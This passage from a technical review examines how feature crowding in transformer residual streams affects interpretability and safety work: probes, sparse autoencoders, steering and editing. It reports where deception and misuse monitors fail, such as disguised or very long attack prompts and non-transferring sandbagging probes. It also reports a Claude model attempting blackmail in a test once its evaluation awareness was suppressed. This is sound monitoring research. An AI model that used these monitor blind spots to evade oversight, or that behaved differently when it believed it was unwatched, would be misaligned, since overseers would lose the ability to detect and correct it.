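Su then changed only how the model calculated the weights, using the last 128 entries of each stored vector instead of all 1,024. With 8 sums, this lowered the average loss over three runs from 2.973 to 2.944, and a control ruled out a change in normalisation as the reason. Both versions stored the same number of vectors at full width, so the improvement came from the weighting. This improvement is nearly as large as the gain from eight times the width in *Virtual Width Networks*, though the models and data differ. Using a quarter of the entries lowered the loss by 0.019 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.032 at 4 billion.

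Large models now use the grouped version. According to Su, Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into 8 groups, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters that groups every four layers. Their use of grouping suggests that the gains justify the overhead, but it does not show what causes the gains. Small gains in small models also call for caution, because *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) found that most published changes to the transformer did not carry over to models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

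### Putting a price on what attention writes

Researchers can also limit how much information components send, rather than the number of dimensions in the stream. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) did this with a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps a residual stream for each. The model had 12 layers, 36 attention heads and a stream of width 192, and sorted photographs into 100 categories.

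Before a head's output reaches the stream, a small network converts it into a message z with random noise. Another network turns the message back into an output of the usual size. Training minimises

$$\text{classification loss}+\beta\sum_{\text{heads, patches}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid \text{output})\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The last term compares the distribution of the message with a fixed distribution p that does not depend on the image. Its average is an upper bound on the information the head sends, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The coefficient β sets how much each nat adds to the loss. Unlike an ordinary transformer, this model has a known source of noise, so the information in its writes has a definite limit.

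Without any attention, the model classified 69.2% of images correctly, compared with 78.2% for an unmodified transformer. Letting attention send about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points, and increasing this to one nat per patch added about 2 more. Attention can therefore supply over a third of its total benefit at one nat per patch, which is less than 0.01 bits per dimension of the stream. Over much of the range, each doubling of the information sent raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

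The model did not spread this information evenly over its heads:

| Price (β) | Heads that send information |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 36 |

Heads that weren't useful enough to justify the communication penalty sent almost nothing, much as toy networks give no capacity to low-value features. The active heads were also selective. At the highest penalty, 99% of patches received less than 0.5 nats, and the active heads in high-penalty models often used only one or two dimensions for their messages. *Transformers as Communication Systems*, a later version of the work, extends the experiment to models that learn from images without labels.

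This experiment measures the value of messages between patches, not the harm from sharing dimensions. MLP blocks could write to the stream without penalty, and the penalty on heads did not depend on whether their outputs overlapped. The number of nats a model sends therefore does not show whether it has interference.

At the highest penalty, the only active head was in the last layer. Its message to a patch indicated whether similar patches appeared elsewhere in the image. When Murphy pasted 4, 16 and then 64 copies of a patch into an image, the message shifted further each time. In models trained from two other random seeds, the active head also detected repetition. At a penalty of 4, the most similar head was again in the last layer. At a penalty of 1, it was in the seventh of the 12 layers, so later layers could use its message.

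## Does crowding make safety-relevant features harder to find and read?

Crowding should make any reading of the stream less accurate, but the best-studied failures of safety probes come mainly from their training data. Finding features that nobody has named is much harder, and crowding is only one reason.

Researchers need one good read direction to read a named feature, such as "this answer is a lie". They can estimate its d numbers from labelled examples. To find unnamed features, they have to recover the whole set of directions from unlabelled vectors, which means estimating about 4 billion numbers for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Many of those features may also be rare. A feature active on one token in 10 million appears only about 100 times in a billion tokens.

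### Two ways to choose a read direction

The simplest probe uses a direction δ, the average stream vector over examples with the feature minus the average over examples without it. If nothing else differs between the two groups, δ points along the feature's write direction, so this probe is a matched read.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how the vectors vary within each group. If $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of that variation, the read direction, as given in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is

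$$r = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\delta.$$

This has the same form as the interference-aware reader in the fourth prediction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no score separates them better than this one. In that case, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, gives the same direction with enough data.

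Suppose a feature adds 1 along the horizontal axis of a plane when it is active. A second feature varies with a standard deviation of 2 along a direction that has a cosine of 0.6 with that axis, and background noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random example with the feature above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe along the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.71, and one along the LDA direction has 0.87. The LDA direction is tilted 34 degrees from the horizontal axis, the first feature's write direction, which makes it almost perpendicular to the second feature.

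Real streams show similar gains. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), probes for false statements by a model had an average AUROC of 0.834 along the mean difference, 0.920 with a form of LDA and 0.928 with logistic regression. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which tested a range of concepts, the gap between LDA and the mean difference was 0.002 in easy cases and 0.117 in hard ones. The mean difference failed mainly on deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. For the last three, logistic regression did at least as well as its average over all concepts, so the stream contained information that the mean difference failed to capture.

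In other cases the adjustment hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the mean difference with logistic regression in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 or 0.99. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups overlapped more. Regularisation, a training penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, may contribute to this agreement because it pulls the trained direction towards the mean difference.

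These results show that a reader can gain by adjusting for interference, but not that the model's own neurons and heads do so, which is the fourth prediction. The covariance also includes every kind of variation within a group, whether or not it comes from overlapping features. The adjustment cancels only interference that was present in the training examples, so it may no longer help if new inputs activate different features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found the mean difference better for specifying a concept on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier. Results improved steadily as the direction moved from the trained probe towards the mean difference.

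### Why deception probes fail on new inputs

Retraining a linear probe on the kind of data it failed on can help show why it failed. If other features interfere too much with the signal, the probe will still be inaccurate. If the probe learned a correlated concept from its original data, or that data left out some kinds of input, retraining on better data will fix it.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception. They had language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character who denies the facts, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, true and false answers both came after the character's prompt. The third used questions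 where the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the correct answer broke it.

The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean that the probe usually ranked false answers as more truthful.

| Training data for the probe | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
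| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The first two probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose 2025 work on detecting strategic deception is a common reference point.

A probe can learn the wrong concept even if all features are perpendicular. If $\Delta_j$ is the difference between the two groups in the average value of feature j, the mean difference is

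$$\delta = \sum_j \Delta_j\, w_j .$$

The probe picks up every feature that differs between the groups, whether or not that feature's direction overlaps the intended one. If the true answers in the training data also follow instructions more often, the probe measures both truth and compliance. If compliance has the larger effect, the probe scores a false answer that follows instructions above a true one that doesn't.

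To break this correlation, von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the system prompt requires a wrong answer. Their new probe is also linear and reads the same model's stream, so its success makes it unlikely that crowding caused the earlier failures. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for known confounders but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

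Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) dataset, where it scored AUROCs of 0.71, 0.87 and 0.61. Probes trained on each target dataset, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play vectors varied most, reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. So the information was linearly readable in 100 of 4,096 dimensions, but the role-play data had led the first probe to a direction that did not transfer well.

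They also searched those 100 directions for small groups on which a probe trained only on role-play would transfer. With about 15 directions, the probe's AUROC on the first insider-trading dataset was 0.93. The search used labelled examples from the target dataset, which a developer facing a new kind of deception would not have. Using a language model to judge which directions looked general enough, without those examples, raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on that dataset, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging.

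"Deception" may also cover several different features. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single universal probe and by up to 0.108 when they picked the best probe for each type of deception afterwards. The choice of training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. According to *Position* (2026), the Goldowsky-Dill probes often react to harmless sarcasm and to a model reciting or translating a deceptive line.

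A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents. It replayed the agents' actions through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's residual stream. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Crowding could contribute most to this kind of error, because interference from many features occasionally adds up to a large false reading. But mislabelled or ambiguous examples would have the same effect, and none of these experiments measured how errors change with the number of active features.

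### Probes that monitor deployed models

Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs, each reading the stream at one middle layer.

| Reader | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks disguised by another model missed |
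|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe over 10-token windows | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The very long prompts resembled ordinary coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a 1,000-token attack makes up only about 0.1% of an average over that many tokens. This interference is between token positions, so it would occur even if every feature had its own dimension. Training on long prompts and taking the highest score over short windows each largely fixed the problem, although the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

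Linear probes can work well when the training data cover the task. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that linear probes were about as robust as separately trained language-model classifiers against a fixed set of attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats.

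More elaborate probes can do better than a text monitor. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a nonlinear probe with about 350,000 parameters on more than a million labelled passages. It reads the stream at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

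A probe meant to detect harm can instead detect whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 methods of reading harm from activations on 15 models, using reworded and disguised requests. At the last token of the request, linear probes did about as well as classifiers given only the text. Just before the reply, the best method caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But that method tracked whether the model was about to refuse, so a monitor based on it would be weakest when the model fully complies.

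### Finding features that nobody has named

The usual tool for finding unnamed features is a sparse autoencoder. It computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex+b),\qquad \hat x = Dz,$$

where the rows of E are read directions and the columns of D are estimates of write directions. Each entry of z is called a latent. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the stream while keeping the total activity of its latents low. Some versions limit the number of active latents instead. The hope is that each latent matches one feature of the model, but researchers have documented several ways in which this fails.

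**Absorption** happens when a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose the model stores "this text is deceptive" along a and "this is a phishing email" along b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. Every phishing email activates both, so its vector is a + b. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction reconstructs this vector perfectly with an activity penalty of 2. The penalty falls to 1.41, with reconstruction still perfect, if the phishing latent writes along a + b and the deception latent is inactive. The deception latent can do this by reading along a − b, which gives 1 for other deceptive texts and 0 for phishing emails, so a monitor that relied on it would miss every phishing email.

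The sparsity penalty causes the problem in this example, together with the fact that one feature implies the other. Crowding does not contribute, because a and b are perpendicular. A supervised probe for deception would avoid the problem if its training data included phishing emails.

**Splitting** happens when a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several narrower ones, such as latents for deception in emails, in code and in games. It can happen without crowding. Splitting adds no activity if each text activates only one of the narrower latents, and their directions can fit the data slightly better. Researchers who want to monitor the general feature then have to find all the narrower latents.

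**Hedging** occurs when there are fewer latents than features. Suppose half of the model's vectors are a and half are a + b, and the autoencoder has only one latent. The direction with the lowest reconstruction error has a cosine of 0.85 with a and 0.53 with b, so the latent mixes two features that are perpendicular in the model. The cause is a shortage of latents rather than dimensions, so an autoencoder with 65,000 latents would have too few for any model with a million features, however wide the stream.

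The **unexplained remainder**, which Shi and colleagues call dark matter, is the part of the stream that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Crowding should produce some of it, because an autoencoder finds its latents in a single step and so has trouble distinguishing weak features from interference. Matching pursuit's advantage in Vompa's experiment with Qwen3-4B fits this explanation. Curved features and features too rare for the autoencoder to have learned would also leave a remainder.

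Crowding also makes it harder to know whether a set of directions is the right one. If there are many more possible directions than dimensions, very different sparse sums of them can approximate the same vector. Barez and colleagues list instability among the known problems with autoencoders, which find different features when trained from different random starting points.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several standard evaluations, including one of how well a description in words predicts when a latent is active. A good score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. Sparse autoencoders can still be useful, since a latent can be a helpful detector without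 matching one of the model's own features.

### Small changes that add up

Overlap could also make readings easier to manipulate. If someone changes the values of many overlapping features slightly, and each change pushes a matched read of feature i the same way, the effects add up. For directions of length 1 and feature changes with a total length of ε (the square root of the sum of their squares), the reading can move by at most

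$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{C_i}},$$

where $C_i$ is the feature's capacity. A feature with its own dimension moves by at most ε. With a million features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the limit is about 16ε.

This is an upper bound, and real inputs may not come close to it. Someone who edits text can only change whole tokens and cannot set a million features independently. The amplification is also measured relative to changes in the features. If the stream changes by a vector of length ε, the value read along a direction of length 1 changes by at most ε, however crowded the stream is.

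Shi and colleagues list Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Stevinson and colleagues (2026) among the works that connect adversarial vulnerability to superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues support the connection, but the mixed results for image classifiers trained to resist attacks show that it is not simple. The Gemini results do not settle whether superposition makes probes vulnerable. The probes missed disguised attacks more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but Flash also missed about a fifth of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% in the same comparison, so some attacks work by making the request itself look harmless.

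### Would a small set of shared directions be easier to read?

Reading would be easier if models kept their most important information in a small, known set of directions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues report evidence for such a set in Anthropic's Claude models. For each vocabulary token, they calculated the direction in the stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, averaged over many texts. Only about 25 of these directions were clearly active at once, and together they accounted for at most 10% of the stream's variance.

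Later components respond unusually strongly to these directions. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified them about 10 times as much as random directions, but did not amplify the write directions of individual neurons in this way. The researchers also split each concept's direction into a part inside this set, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another just before the model named an item it had selected. Swapping only the part inside the set put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

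Such a set is useful for monitoring because each direction comes with a word attached, so researchers need no labelled examples, and because few directions are active at a time. A rough calculation suggests that the other 90% of the variance would not obscure them. Suppose 25 active directions share 10% of the energy in a stream of width 4,096, and everything else is spread evenly. A matched read of an active direction then gives a signal about four times the standard deviation of the interference. If researchers scanned the directions for 100,000 words, only two or three inactive ones would score as high by chance. Real interference is less even, so the true number of false positives could be much higher.

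The method detected signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail someone, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings before it replied. Removing the directions for such words reduced the share of responses that described the situation as a test from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. The readings therefore reflected something that affected the model's behaviour. This case study does not give a false-alarm rate, so it is not directly comparable with the probes above.

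The method can only name concepts that correspond to single tokens, and most of the stream's content lies outside the directions for those concepts. The researchers warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not involve these directions at all.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) describes a different kind of privileged structure. Guda removed the direction of the predicted token from the stream and measured how the rest varied between prompts. In instruction-tuned models, the leading part of that variation had about four effective dimensions, with no clear increase as the stream grew wider. With more varied prompts the figure was about 14, so it depends on what the prompts ask for. If methods based on a model's outputs mostly reveal this narrow part, they will cover a shrinking share of the stream as models get wider. It is unclear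 whether this part overlaps with the directions in the Claude study. Guda says the two results are hard to compare, because the Claude study's result concerns the middle layers and Guda's starts from a direction in the final layer.

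## Does crowding make edits to safety-relevant features spill over?

Changing one feature inside a language model often changes behaviour the edit wasn't meant to affect, which is called spillover. Crowding, the general shortage of dimensions, should cause very slight spillover onto nearly every other feature. The measured spillover is large, falls mainly on certain behaviours, and almost disappears when researchers add a random direction instead of a meaningful one. Most of it therefore seems to come from directions that many components use and from features that depend on each other, and less of it from crowding.

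### How far one added vector reaches

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to the stream while the model runs. A unit vector v shifts the reading along a read direction r by r·v. Suppose n unit read directions cover the d dimensions evenly, which means that $\sum_j r_j r_j^{\mathsf T}=(n/d)\,I$. The squared shifts then add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j\cdot v)^2 \;=\; v^{\mathsf T}\Big(\sum_j r_j r_j^{\mathsf T}\Big)v \;=\; \frac{n}{d}.$$

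If v is one of the read directions, the intended shift contributes 1 to this total. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the total is about 244, so unintended shifts contribute about 243. These are spread over the other 999,999 readings, and a typical (root-mean-square) unintended shift is only 0.016.

Shifts this small have little effect on a reader with a threshold. In the earlier example with 40 active features, interference gave every reading a standard deviation of 0.099. Adding v is like activating one more feature, which raises the standard deviation to 0.100. If each reader fires at half the normal signal, the expected number of false alarms per million readings rises from 0.2 to 0.3. An attention head's value matrix has no threshold and passes the shift on, but the shift is small compared with the interference already there.

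The number of false alarms rises quickly with the length of the added vector. Ignoring normalisation, a vector five times as long gives about 36, and one ten times as long gives about 3,400. But a vector of ten units would be longer than the stream vector itself, which is about 6.3 units long in this example. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, set their steering vectors to about 15% of the stream's length, which they say is within the effective range found in earlier work. That would be just under one unit here, so crowding alone should cause little spillover at ordinary strengths.

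Deleting a unit direction u works similarly. It replaces x with $x-(u\cdot x)\,u$, so a matched read of feature j loses a share $(w_j\cdot u)^2$ of its signal. For a random u, this share averages 1/d. Deleting two random directions from a stream of width 4,096 should therefore remove about 0.05% of a typical feature's signal.

### Deleting two directions that many heads share

Wang used coupling scores to select the two directions to delete, rather than picking them at random. A direction's score is the sum of its squared coupling coefficients with the read and write matrices of every attention head and with the matrices that connect the stream to the vocabulary and to token positions. From the ten highest-scoring perpendicular directions, Wang chose the two that couple most strongly to token position relative to token identity, because copying earlier text depends on position. Wang removed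 both directions at the input of every layer and again before the final prediction.

| Model | Copying advantage lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) | Same rise for two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 0.0 |

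Random pairs removed at most 3% of the copying advantage, so the baseline calculation works well for them. It fails for the chosen pair because the model does not use all directions evenly. In Pythia-6.9B, two of the 4,096 dimensions were essential.

The damage to ordinary text was severe. A rise of 1.3 nats means the model gives the correct next token about 3.7 times less probability on average. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so rises of 8 to 10 nats leave the Pythia models almost unable to predict text, and their loss of copying is part of that general breakdown. The damage to the GPT-2 models was more selective. Deleting the two directions of greatest variance in GPT-2 small removed slightly less copying (87.4%) but raised the text loss by 7.0 nats instead of 1.6.

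This spillover can occur even if no other feature uses the same direction. Many heads need information about position, and Wang's method looks for directions that many heads share. Deleting information that many heads use will affect all of them.

The random-direction baseline failed in one model, GPT-Neo-125M. Deleting two random directions there removed 60% to 98% of the copying advantage, so Wang left the model out of the comparison. Some component of the stream vector may be so large that even a random direction overlaps with it enough for the deletion to disturb much weaker signals.

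### Side effects of steering

Steering studies provide a better test because they measure many behaviours at once. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark covering nine areas of safety, including refusal, hallucination and bias, reports that steering one safety behaviour routinely affects others. However, behavioural results alone cannot show whether crowding or something else causes these effects.

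*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a list of 67, ranging from concision to detecting harmful intent. Each steering direction was the mean difference between prompts that express a behaviour and prompts that suppress it. For each of three open models, the researchers generated about 128,000 responses at different steering strengths, and another language model scored each response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

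Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random steering directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

The random directions directly test crowding. By the calculation above, a random vector shifts the readings of other features by the same total as a real steering vector of equal length, apart from the one intended shift. If these many small shifts caused the side effects, random directions should have caused them too. The comparison is inexact because the median leaves out pairs with no detectable effect, and because later layers may respond less to random directions than to meaningful ones. But neither problem easily explains a gap of about 30 times.

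*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar for the steered trait itself. Adding a random perpendicular unit vector to a steering direction changed the strength of traits such as formality and politeness by only about 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model.

The side effects also have too much structure to be random interference. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in Ong and colleagues' table of effects. It ran from brevity to behaviours such as taking initiative and explaining in depth. The table had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling. Response length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern isn't just a difference in answer length.

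### Which overlap matters

Ong and colleagues found that the overlap between two steering directions, measured by their cosine, only weakly predicted how much steering one behaviour affected the other. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several alternative measures explained 23%. The similarity of the behaviours' written descriptions was a weaker predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. A low cosine with a direction for refusal was no evidence that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

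Side effects are often asymmetric, even though cosine similarity is symmetric. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

This pattern can arise even when the two steering vectors don't overlap, if the model reads behaviours along different directions from those the edits write to. For example, suppose the steering vectors are perpendicular, with $v_A=(1,0)$ and $v_B=(0,1)$, and the model reads behaviour A along $r_A=(1,-0.5)$ and behaviour B along $r_B=(0.5,1)$. Each vector raises its own behaviour's reading by 1, but adding $v_A$ also raises B's reading by 0.5, and adding $v_B$ lowers A's by 0.5. Spillover here depends on the overlap between one edit's write direction and the other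 behaviour's read direction, which is consistent with the earlier result that heavily overlapping write directions can still be read separately.

Ong and colleagues used this idea to forecast side effects from unsteered text alone. They trained a linear probe for each behaviour, estimated how later layers transform an added vector, and took the dot product of the transformed vector with the probe. For new steering directions, the forecasts had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects. Among the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Effects measured on different prompts had correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 with each other, so the forecasts leave most of the predictable variation unexplained.

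The most direct evidence that crowding matters comes from steering individual features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four models and counted how many features changed in a later layer. Duan measured crowding as the average absolute cosine between a feature's direction and those of its nearest neighbours.

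| Model | Best single predictor of the number of later features changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | Size of the direct effect on the output | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Size of the direct effect on the output | 0.46 |

Prediction was weaker overall in the fourth model, Gemma-2-2B. Geometry was still useful in Llama, but it barely predicted the number of changed features in Pythia. In GPT-2, Duan used geometry to choose features that should steer cleanly. On new text, these features changed 13% fewer later features per unit of effect than the features predicted to steer least cleanly.

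Even the GPT-2 result could have another cause. Several latents in a crowded neighbourhood may come from splitting a single feature, in which case one change in the model would count as a change in many later latents. When Duan replaced Llama's autoencoders with ones four times as large, side effects remained predictable, but choosing features by those predictions became less reliable.

### Overlap that comes from shared meaning

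Many safety-relevant directions overlap far more than crowding can explain. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) measured cosines between directions for the five main personality traits in psychology. The cosine was 0.68 between extraversion and openness, and −0.55 between neuroticism and agreeableness. A stream with thousands of dimensions has ample room for five perpendicular directions, and even random directions in it have cosines of a few hundredths at most. Pan and colleagues also report cosines of up to 0.3 to 0.5 between persona vectors, which are directions for character traits that other researchers introduced in 2025.

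These overlaps most likely come from the training text. *PERSONA* (2026) attributes the similarity between its directions for "nervous" and "careless" to descriptions of anxious people who are also distracted or clumsy. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, but its data had almost no examples that were warm but not sycophantic. A direction estimated from such data mixes the two traits even if the model stores them separately.

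Large overlaps can still predict spillover. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studied a speech model and calculated each emotion's direction from two separate groups of speakers. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, barely higher than the 0.60 between anger and surprise, so the directions hardly distinguished the two emotions. The two sadness directions were closer to each other than to any other emotion's direction, by a cosine margin of 0.58. The size of this margin separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers.

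Overlap and shared meaning are hard to tell apart. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, overlap between related words sometimes helped the networks, which makes the two even harder to separate. A clean test would compare pairs of features with the same cosine, some related in meaning and some unrelated, but none of these studies did so.

### Correcting for overlap

Pan and colleagues tried to remove spillover by correcting for it mathematically. They steered language models towards one of four values in answers about climate change, such as accuracy or social justice. In one Llama model, most of their steering methods produced directions with pairwise cosines of 0.70 to 0.85. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the K steering directions, and let a be the list of shifts a user wants along them. The corrected steering vector is

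$$v = D\,(D^{\mathsf T}D)^{-1}a,$$

which makes $D^{\mathsf T}v=a$, so the vector shifts each direction by exactly the requested amount. This is the decorrelator from CDMA theory, with the sender doing the work instead of the receiver.

Correcting an edit so that it doesn't shift other features requires a longer vector when the feature directions overlap. If four directions have pairwise cosines of 0.8, adding a unit vector along one of them shifts each of the other three by 0.8. The corrected vector leaves those three unchanged, but it must be about twice as long to shift the target by 1.

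A judge model compared steered answers with unsteered ones. With the correction, a smaller Llama model's steered answers put more emphasis on the target value in 56.8% of comparisons, up from 55.2% without it. For the other values, the figure fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Pan and colleagues count this as an improvement because the gap between target and non-target values grew from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points. But 50% means no change, so the uncorrected vector barely affected the other values on average, while the corrected one suppressed them. Limits on answer length may force such a tradeoff.

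The experiment also included directions from trained probes, which were already nearly perpendicular. Without correction, their gap was 5.8 points, about the same as for the strongly overlapping directions, so low overlap did not make steering more precise. Instructing the model to emphasise a value gave a gap of 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected vector's 14.0.

Removing the overlap between directions can also make steering much less effective, as *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found when it made its trait directions strictly perpendicular. The paper suggests that removing the shared parts pushes the directions outside the range of vectors the model normally produces.

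### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Developers want to protect a model's safety training while training it further on other tasks. If safety occupied its own subspace, they could filter out any weight change within it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models.

One study calculated how alignment training had changed each weight matrix and found the directions of greatest change. It then trained the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight changes that lay in those directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping an equal share in random directions. It also preserved more of the harmfulness, though the differences were sometimes small. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping three quarters of the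 directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with about 3.55 for random directions.

The researchers also trained models on a mixture that was 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the alignment directions. Accuracy in mathematics fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Removing the alignment directions was therefore worse than removing random ones at reducing harm while preserving ability.

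Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, but their results don't show that crowding is the reason. The directions that alignment training changes most may simply be the ones the rest of the model responds to strongly on any task.

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that crowding matters, using a theoretical model in which features overlap. It proves that estimating the safety subspace directly from the overlapping representation leaves an error that never vanishes, while using sparse-autoencoder features can make the error as small as desired. In practice, this advantage depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the model's features, and feature absorption and splitting make good recovery doubtful.

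### Editing facts

Knowledge editing changes a stored fact by altering a weight matrix. Many methods treat an MLP block's output matrix W as a memory. The activity of the block's neurons is a key k, which identifies a subject, and the write Wk contains what the model knows about it. To change the output for a key $k^*$ by a vector e, the simplest update is

$$\Delta W=\frac{e\,k^{*\mathsf T}}{\lVert k^*\rVert^2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta W\,k=\frac{k^*\cdot k}{\lVert k^*\rVert^2}\;e .$$

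Any other key $k$ that overlaps with $k^*$ also gets part of the change. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to long sequences of edits and shows that the edits don't interfere with each other if the representations of different facts are perpendicular.

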